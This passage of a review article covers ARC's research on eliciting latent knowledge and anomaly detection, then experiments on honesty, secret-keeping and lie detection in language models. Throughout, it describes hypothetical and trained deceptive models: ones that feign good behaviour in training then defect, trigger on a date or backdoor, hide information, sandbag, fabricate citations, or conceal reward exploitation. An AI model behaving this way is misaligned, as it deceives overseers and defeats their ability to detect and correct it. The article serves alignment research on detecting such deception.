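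In this method, the developers compare the predictor's workings in one case with its workings in others, all in the predictor's own terms, so nobody has to know which part of the predictor represents the diamond. ARC's earlier proposals needed a translation from the predictor's terms into human ones. People contribute only by choosing training cases they are confident about. The test gives them much less information than a reporter would, because it can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what happened.

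The Alignment Research Center hoped the same test would catch a model that deceives its developers. For example, a model that wants to produce paperclips might forecast videos accurately in training because it expects to be replaced otherwise, then give false forecasts once in use to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, but the forecasts vary because of the model's beliefs about the videos in training and because of its strategy later. If the test detected this difference, the developers could shut the model down and retrain it. That would not be enough if the shutdown caused a catastrophe, or if nobody could tell the right answer in the case the test flagged.

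### False alarms

A real predictor will have many reasons to forecast a diamond, and some of its training cases may involve tampering that nobody noticed. ARC therefore proposed a cautious rule. The developers choose a threshold above the share of training cases that they think could involve tampering, say 1%. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the training cases might then be the full set of good reasons. A new forecast passes only if every such set accounts for it. With invented figures, the rule works like this:

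| Why the camera shows a diamond | Share of training cases | Share that the other reasons cover | A new case of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% | 3% | Passes |
| The lock stops a thief | 2.5% | 97.5% | Passes |
| The camera repeats an old frame | 0.4% | 99.6% | Raises an alarm |
| A dog scares a thief away | 0.1% | 99.9% | Raises an alarm |

The rule flags the faulty camera but also the dog, which is harmless and equally unusual. ARC considered such false alarms mild. Developers could lower the threshold if their training cases were clean enough, or have the AI system choose plans that succeed for the usual mix of reasons. The rule also lets a set of reasons leave out only whole mechanisms, not individual cases. Otherwise, some set would always exclude the new case, and every forecast would raise an alarm.

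A more serious problem arises when the AI system does something new and good. If nobody tried to rob the vault in training, that was always why the diamond was safe. When a clever defence then stops a thief, the diamond appears on camera for a new reason, and the test may flag the defence as readily as a faked picture. But the owner bought the SmartVault to find defences that people would not think of.

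As a remedy, ARC suggested a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody comes, or when the system stops a thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. When a thief tampers with both, the readings are normal for some other reason. The developers could look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet in training, and accept any new forecast in which the causes pass through the same point. ARC mostly put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

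The Alignment Research Center encouraged other groups to try anomaly detection on existing models, which it thought were too weak to pose hard cases of ELK. One possible test is to train a network with a backdoor, so that it behaves normally unless its input contains a hidden trigger, and see whether the detector notices when the trigger takes effect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested a variety of detectors on language models with planted quirks and found that they worked well on some tasks but not reliably across all of them. These detectors looked for unusual patterns inside the models and did not use the kind of explanations ARC wanted, so the results are little evidence of whether ARC's version would work.

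### Estimates that presume independence

ARC's plan requires a precise definition of an explanation. Requiring a proof would be too strict, because even if a predictor simulated every atom in the vault, nobody could prove from its parameters that a diamond in the room now will probably be there in a minute. Mathematicians and physicists often explain things without proving them, and in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu tried to work out the rules for doing so. Xu told AXRP that the hope was to use these rules to define a mechanistic anomaly precisely.

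The basic rule is to treat two things as unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and then to correct the estimate. For example, we can use this rule to estimate the number of twin primes below 1,000, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. There are 168 primes in this range, so a random number in it has a 16.8% chance of being prime. If we assume that a number being prime doesn't affect the chance that the number two above it is prime, we should expect about 1,000 × 0.168 × 0.168 = 28 pairs.

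However, every prime after 2 is odd, and adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number. Of the 500 odd numbers, 167 are prime, or 33.4%, and 500 × 0.334 × 0.334 gives about 56 pairs. The estimate can also account for multiples of 3. After 3 and 5, the two primes in a pair must lie on either side of a multiple of 6, which leaves 166 possible pairs. About half of the numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 are prime, so the estimate falls to about 41.

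| What the estimate takes into account | Pairs below 1,000 |
|---|---|
| How common primes are | 28 |
| Primes after 2 are odd | 56 |
| Primes after 3 are not multiples of 3 | 41 |
| Actual number | 35 |

Doing the same for 5 and 7 lowers the estimate to about 38. The first correction was sound, yet it made the estimate worse. A new consideration can overturn a heuristic explanation in this way, but not a proof.

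A similar method works for neural networks. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and estimates the average and spread of each neuron's value in the first layer, then uses these to estimate the same quantities for the second layer, and so on to the output. The crudest version assumes that the neurons in a layer vary independently. Better versions track how pairs of neurons vary together, then groups of three or more. Statisticians measure these relationships with quantities called cumulants, so ARC calls the method cumulant propagation. An explanation specifies which relationships the method must track in a particular network.

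According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network, because an algorithm will use it. People don't have to understand it, whereas they had to understand the account *z* in imitative generalization. This removes one of the main obstacles to that proposal, though people still have to decide what to ask the algorithm.

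In late 2022 ARC was dividing its time about equally between defining explanations, working out how to use them to detect anomalies, and finding them. It thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible. In 2023 it offered prizes for solving two problems about filling in missing entries in a matrix. ARC reported receiving useful submissions but no complete solution.

### Estimating rare behaviour

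By 2024 ARC had found another use for explanations, which was to help estimate the probability of bad behaviour too rare to turn up in any sample. In *Low probability estimation*, ARC researcher Jacob Hilton (2025) showed why testing may not be enough with the example of a model that might behave well until it detected that the year was 2032. Developers could run such a model on millions of ordinary inputs without seeing anything wrong, but the bad behaviour could become common once 2032 arrived.

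Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested several ways of doing this on small language models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a model would produce a word that it almost never produces. One type of method searches for inputs that lead to the word, then corrects the estimate for having looked for them. Another measures the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to extreme values. Both did better than plain sampling, and searching for inputs did best. The success of search was not encouraging for ARC's larger purpose, because a search helps only if it can find the dangerous input, and a deceptive model might recognise the inputs that developers can construct.

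The Alignment Research Center gives a simple example in which understanding a model would greatly reduce the number of runs needed to measure a risk. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three things go wrong, each with a one in a million chance, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18, and developers would need about 10^18 runs to measure it by sampling. If they knew the structure, they could measure each of the three chances separately, with about three million runs in total.

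Developers could use such estimates in training by building a detector that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, looking for situations in which the estimated chance of a catastrophe is high, and training the model to lower it. But a model that is smarter than the detector may produce a catastrophe that the detector doesn't recognise, which is the original problem again. An accurate estimate of how often the camera will show a missing diamond doesn't help if a thief fakes the picture. ARC intended anomaly detection to catch such cases.

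### Matolcsi's objection

David Matolcsi, who had worked on ARC's theoretical research, published a series of posts in 2025 about obstacles to its plans. One of his objections concerns what an explanation should leave out, since an explanation of limited size can't cover every feature of a large network. A similar problem arises in ordinary training, because a network's capacity is also limited. A preference for simple solutions handles this surprisingly well in practice, although it doesn't rule out a model that schemes against its developers.

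ARC needs more than that. A plan to misbehave in 2032 doesn't affect how well the model performs in training, and describing the plan doesn't make anything else about the model simpler. A search for the best explanation of the model's performance would therefore not need to include it. But the search can't include everything irrelevant to performance, because there is far too much of it. It would have to pick out scheming and ignore the rest, and Matolcsi did not see how it could.

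This is a strong objection, and it resembles the failure of imitative generalization, in which the search dropped the dictionary of human concepts because the dictionary did not improve the predictions. ARC's best answer so far is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as gradient descent adds it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by ARC researcher Mike Winer, gives another reason to do this. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's parameters could end up scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but a record of how the parameters developed might still help.

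Such a record might include a scheme that has no effect on the training loss, but developers would still need a way to recognise structure and describe it briefly. Winer, who stresses that he speaks only for himself, writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC gave itself a more definite target, which was to predict a network's average output at least as well as someone who simply runs the network many times. If a person runs it on *N* random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by *N*. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator which, given a suitable explanation, achieves

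squared error ≤ variance / *N*

on average over a range of questions about the network, in about the time that *N* runs would take. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's parameters. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC uses without a formal definition. Roughly, it must never extrapolate from inputs it has checked to inputs it hasn't. Suppose a simple argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but the network then outputs 1 on each of the first 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs and keep 0 as its estimate for all the others until there was a reason to change it. ARC wants this counterintuitive behavior because a deceptive model also behaves well on every input that anyone tries, so good behavior on those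 inputs shouldn't count as evidence about the rest.

The Alignment Research Center argues that such an estimator could keep up with sampling, because a large error in its estimate must have a cause that an explanation can include. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 in 49% of cases, when a simple argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. The cause might be that only the first 10 bits affect the output. Given an explanation that includes this fact, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

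ARC's clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte, Winer and colleagues, including Hilton and Christiano. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next. The paper covers networks with random parameters, as they are before training. For a given accuracy, its best method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of neurons in each layer.

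ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of cumulant propagation beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. With the computation needed for a million samples, ARC's method could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%, while sampling is nearly useless for probabilities well below one in a million. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method was often slower than sampling because ARC had not tried to optimise it.

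Random networks have learned nothing, so they contain no hidden knowledge. Training makes some complicated relationships between neurons much more important, and the method would have to identify which ones. The method also breaks down as networks get deeper. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to improve it, with a prize pool of $100,000. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed on 17 October.

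Trained networks are still very hard to explain even when they are tiny. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Those that ARC has studied longest receive a list of numbers and have to say which is the second largest:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Can ARC explain the accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
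| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

For the smallest network, ARC worked out from the parameters that the two numbers always affect the answer in opposite directions. For some inputs one number has a stronger effect, but never in a way that makes the answer wrong. For the rest, the two effects are almost equal in strength, so the network goes wrong only when the numbers are almost the same, and ARC could calculate how often that happens. This involved checking each region of possible inputs separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially as lists get longer. In the 432-parameter network, ARC found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far and others that leave one number out, but it couldn't use these findings to estimate the accuracy well. It would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough. Frontier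 language models have many billions of parameters, so ARC is very far from being able to explain them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also can't deduce from a network how often people will ask it for homework help, so its methods will have to use samples to learn about the world but analyse the network without them. Winer thought this was now a series of manageable technical questions, but ARC had spent very little time on them. ARC had also mostly put off work on detecting anomalies. Nobody had stated that idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and Winer wrote that he couldn't begin to say how it would work. ARC had made good progress on predicting how often a model's outputs look bad, but little on its original problem of recognising outputs that look good for the wrong reasons.

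ARC still studies training methods. In what it calls mechanistic training, gradient descent would adjust a network to improve an estimate of its behaviour, rather than its measured score on a sample of inputs. The estimate could take account of a rare disaster that had never occurred in training. ARC has tried a small version, in which one network learned to imitate another using only such estimates. The method worked, but no better than ordinary training.

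### People at ARC, and Christiano's return

ARC also housed a separate team, ARC Evals, whose work had little to do with ELK. Elizabeth Barnes led the team, which tested whether language models could do dangerous things on their own. It became an independent organisation, METR, in December 2023.

Christiano left ARC in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He was its technical lead, according to his website, and worked on testing the most advanced models. In August 2026 he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as executive director, while still advising CAISI one day a week. Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. ARC lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. Christiano has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI,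 the company he left in 2021. As a government adviser, he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC's plan depends on two bets. One is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He thinks this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually. The other is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the network by gradient descent. He gives this less than an even chance.

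He puts ARC's overall chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He once gave a 50% chance to a worst-case solution to ELK, and the current goals are narrower than that, so his optimism has fallen by more than the drop from 50% to 10%. He also thinks that if the plan fails, ARC will quite probably find out within 6 to 12 months, because it can now measure whether its estimates beat sampling. The ELK report had no comparable test, since the builder could always propose another training method.

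A reader asked Christiano what an explanation of a chess program would reveal. He answered that it would never contain a statement about whether the program was trying to win, but someone who used it to estimate the program's chances of winning would get a lower number in games where the program wasn't trying. Similarly, developers could estimate how likely an investigation was to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump if a model began to seize power. Christiano acknowledged that this fails if the model takes over in a way no investigation would notice. To deal with such cases, developers would have to refer to the causes of what they observe, as in the 2022 example of the diamond and the pressure plate.

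### Training methods outside ARC

Changing how developers train models remains a large part of alignment research, even after ARC's change of direction. By Christiano's account, most alignment research in 2026 aims to influence how models generalize, to stop them from doing harm, or to detect misalignment. A commenter objected that most of the work consists of building training environments vaguely connected with good behaviour. Christiano was happy to count that as an attempt to influence generalization.

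Researchers also kept working on debate, which ARC had found insufficient in the worst case, and on other ways to train models to answer honestly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocol and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* are recent examples. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers* (reprinted in Fred Talks, 2026), about using language models to scale up research on scalable oversight.

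Christiano regards much of this work as valuable. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's research the most promising backup plan if they do. He thinks it fairly likely that developers will lose control of AI by badly applying existing methods that could work in principle, and calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

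## What experiments on language models show

ARC turned to ELK partly on a guess that a neural network trained to answer questions people can check may not be honest about questions they can't. Several months before the ELK report, Christiano proposed testing this on existing models in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021).

### Holding back one kind of question

Christiano started from a model like GPT-3, which learns to predict sentences in both English and French without a large set of translations. To predict French well, the model has to pick up a lot about what French sentences mean. Its developers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check answers about grammar in a textbook and answers about the meanings of words in a dictionary, but they have no way to check answers about tone, such as whether a speaker is angry or sad.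 The experiment would go like this:

1. The researchers train the model on correct answers about grammar and definitions.
2. They also reward answers about tone that sound plausible, without checking whether they are right.
3. Bilingual speakers then grade the model's answers about tone.
4. The researchers compare these grades with those of a second model, which trained on correct answers about tone as well.

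Rewarding plausibility rules out irrelevant answers, such as a dictionary definition in reply to a question about tone. The model can then either answer questions about tone truthfully or make up something convincing. Since it has to answer truthfully about grammar and definitions anyway, answering every question truthfully may be the easiest thing to learn.

Christiano wanted three to five categories of question, rather than a thousand, because he thought the real situation would involve only a few big jumps. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. They get some right only after a very thorough analysis, and they never get others right.

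He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. He did not expect models like GPT-3 to learn the instrumental policy of saying whatever people would believe, so if they did badly, the failure would probably have more ordinary causes that researchers could study right away. He worried mainly that a success might mean little, because the text that models learn from contains honest answers to questions about French but few convincing fake ones. Honesty about French might therefore come easily even if honesty about things no human knows did not. He also suggested trying a model that plays the computer game StarCraft and has never read anything about it.

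A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result above 80%, and expected rewarding plausibility to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct. Christiano replied that a model has to understand what words mean to people before it can pass every check they think of, which leaves few ways to pass apart from telling the truth. The commenter thought many partly inaccurate ways of answering would also pass. They agreed that a negative result would count against people who expect honesty to generalize, but not against people who rely on amplification or debate.

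### Looking for the truth inside a model

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it reads a text, rather than in its answers. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out such a method.

The researchers gave the model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations. They then trained a probe, a very small model that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. They did not give the probe any correct answers. Instead, they trained it to minimise

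[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when the probe gives one answer a probability near 0. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 has no loss from the first term but 0.25 from the second.

On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions paired with wrong answers. Most models resisted, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model still seemed to represent the right answers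 when it gave wrong ones.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. Only one model was misled much, and it was copying mistakes from its prompt, not deceiving anyone. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". The researchers chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. They did describe a way to avoid this in principle.

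Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can get zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one that has nothing to do with the true answers. For example, a probe gets zero loss if it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever a question is more than ten words long, and does the reverse for shorter questions.

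The proof does not determine which probe training will find, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many probes identified the added word every time. In another version, each prompt included Alice's opinion, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

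A probe that reports Alice's opinion is a small-scale version of ARC's human simulator. Her opinions are as consistent as the truth, and in these prompts they were more prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues expected other methods based on consistency to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a simulated character believes. Their proof is directly relevant to ARC's worst case because it shows a specific way a training method can fail. It is weaker evidence about typical cases, since the researchers added the distractions and the probes did fairly well without them.

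Later work supports the more optimistic view of typical cases. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trains a model on self-generated labels that fit together well. On three tasks, including checking mathematical answers and recognising common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct labels. The models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

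ARC's two reporters give the same answers in training and different ones later. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) set up a similar choice for probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models, using eight base models and 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

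The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe could do well in training by tracking either the truth or the answer the model was about to give, because the two differ only on Bob's questions.

Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and probes trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's. The best method trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the researchers used questions of all difficulties. Probes on the network's middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed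 the model's output instead.

The researchers also built an anomaly detector using only Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, but such detectors are not reliable on every task.

These results are encouraging for the typical case, because the honest solution was available and simple methods often found it. But the models learned the right answers from correct labels in the same training that taught them Bob's mistakes, and the questions used ordinary human concepts. In ARC's worst case, the model's concepts may not match human ones at all. Some methods were also sensitive to wording. In a test on one model, Mistral 7B, the two methods that use no labels recovered 67% and 59% of the gap, but almost none of it when the phrasing of the questions varied. The best method that uses labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

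### Weak teachers and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) examines what happens when the training labels contain mistakes. A small model stands in for the human overseer and labels the training data, and a much larger model, called the student, learns from those labels. The researchers then test the student against the correct answers.

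They report how much of the gap between teacher and student the training recovers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 90% if it trained on correct labels. If it reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. The results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, largest students | Often above 50% |
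| The same questions, smallest teacher and largest student | About 25%, or nearly 80% with an added loss term |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some closer pairs |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The added term rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they disagree with the teacher's. It improved results a lot on most language questions, but no method helped consistently on every task. Some of the worst results were in predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers train chatbots.

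The experiment also tested ARC's concern that a model might learn to predict its overseer's mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the teacher's errors. On the language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that peak required the correct answers, which the overseers of a superhuman model would not have.

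Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although Christiano had expected imitation to get easier as models became more capable. This may not count against his prediction, because the students had little reason to have learned how a small language model goes wrong, whereas a future model will probably have learned a great deal about how people go wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists this as an important difference from the real problem. Another is that the students had already been trained on huge amounts of text by people who knew the answers, which is a version of Christiano's concern about French. The experiment is therefore good evidence that strong models often generalize beyond weak labels, but much weaker evidence about whether a superhuman model would.

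### Models trained to keep a secret

In the more recent *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One version of Gemma 2 9B gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction without revealing what it was.

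The researchers tested whether various techniques helped a smaller model, the auditor, guess the secret. As a baseline, the auditor saw only a question and the audited model's reply. A refusal gave no information about the secret.

The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Getting the model to write the user's side of the conversation also worked well. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction. They worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed the word itself. Asking for it in another language helped.

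Techniques that read the model's activations also improved on the baseline, but by less. A model does not need to use its secret to refuse a question, so the secret may not appear in the activations when it refuses. This is a practical difficulty for any reporter that reads a predictor's internal state, although ARC's predictor has to use the facts about the diamond to make its forecast.

The success rates are high partly because the task was easy. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, had only two genders to choose from, and had five guesses at the encoded instruction. The models also learned their secrets in a single round of training, and secrets that develop over much longer training may be harder to extract. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) makes the test more natural by using models, such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, that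 already withhold information on censored subjects. It scores their replies partly by how many relevant facts they mention, so the researchers need to know those facts beforehand.

### Do these models believe what they deny?

A model that says something false is lying only if it believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the false statement, or have learned to produce it as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the relevant beliefs. They asked Cywiński and colleagues' model for female users new questions that indirectly depended on the user's gender, and it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

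Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. These models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the researchers could keep only the cases in which a model's reasoning clearly showed the belief it was hiding. One model reasoned that its user was a woman, denied knowing this when asked, and used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French. Other models deliberately did badly at mathematics or made up academic citations.

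The researchers then tested several lie detectors. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, for which guessing gives 0.5. The table compares models that a prompt told to lie with models trained to lie:

| Lie detector | Prompted to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
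| Probe that reads activations as the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the models' written reasoning and scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage. It would be less useful against a model that did not reveal its reasoning.

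The probe based on "Did you lie?" still scored 0.85 when a prompt told the models to keep the user's gender secret, so the training itself probably made it less accurate. The other two detectors did badly even in that easier test. But in tests of 31 models with two billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, though those tests used only lies that the models told because of a prompt.

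Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for finding misbehaviour. They distinguish this from a stronger hope, that a detector will let people say with high confidence what a model believes even if the model is being dishonest. The stronger hope is much closer to what ARC wanted from ELK, and they consider it well out of reach for current methods.

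### Does honesty carry over to new kinds of lie?

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, ran an experiment similar in design to Christiano's. They collected about 200,000 truthful and untruthful answers in 12 settings. In some settings, models flattered a user or pretended to be bad at chess. Others came from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate on that benchmark but not more honest.

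The researchers trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the types of lie, and tested them on the other half. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without special training. The models seemed to have learned what particular lies look like. For example, training on one kind of pretended inability helped them say whether they had pretended to be weak at chess, but training on other types of lie hardly helped.

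Christiano expected this kind of ordinary failure to come before the instrumental policy. No result suggests that the models were predicting what their trainers would believe. Some of them may have made false statements without representing them as false. In one setting, a star next to a wrong answer led the model to choose it, and the model then gave a different reason for its choice. The part of its computation that produced the explanation may have had no information about the star's effect. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

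Hopkins and colleagues got much better results from a larger model, Qwen3-235B. Without special training, it identified lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. This suggests that more capable models may be able to report many ordinary lies when asked, but it doesn't show that training on some lies makes a model honest about others.

In other experiments, honesty training did carry over. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more likely to admit hidden objectives, which is the sort of result Christiano hoped for. However, the models were given these objectives in a prompt that also told them to keep the objectives secret, and that instruction may be a weak reason to lie. The method also works only if a model can put its objective into words.

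*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a separate honest persona that developers can switch on. The researchers tested it on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit made-up flaws in its scoring and to hide that it did so. The honest persona detected this behaviour with 96% accuracy. When the researchers switched it on in an empty conversation, it often listed the flaws the model had learned to exploit. Some of the accuracy probably comes from shortcuts, because a different model wrote the persona's training examples.

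These results all concern typical cases. The mixed findings on transfer are a reason to doubt that honesty will generalize automatically, but a failure on one model does not show that every training method must fail. Nor would successful transfer rule out ARC's human simulator.

### Questions nobody can check

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies told by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the contest, reached an AUROC of 0.926 on the public tests without using information from inside the models. Its method first has a much smaller model answer the user's question without seeing the tested model's reply. The smaller model then splits that reply into separate claims and judges whether the reply is deceptive. Adding information from inside the tested model raised the score only to 0.945, and another team beat both scores on the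 last day.

The method works mainly because the smaller model already contains many of the facts. EleutherAI was unsure how a weaker model could help judge a stronger one when the stronger model lied about something the weaker one couldn't check. For example, if someone has tampered with the SmartVault's camera in a way that nobody understands, the weaker model can't tell any better than the owner whether the diamond is there.

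Researchers running these experiments have a similar advantage. They can measure a model's honesty only by comparing its answers with something they already know, such as the correct sum, the secret word or a belief that appears in its written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can discover some other way.

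Researchers can get somewhat closer to the real problem by using questions that people answer badly but that have recorded answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes tasks on which models do far better than people, and its method worked much better on those tasks than training on human labels. This is evidence that developers can sometimes draw out abilities that human overseers lack. But people can still state and look up the answers. None of these experiments tests a model whose knowledge has no clear translation into human concepts, the case that led ARC to reject its own training methods.
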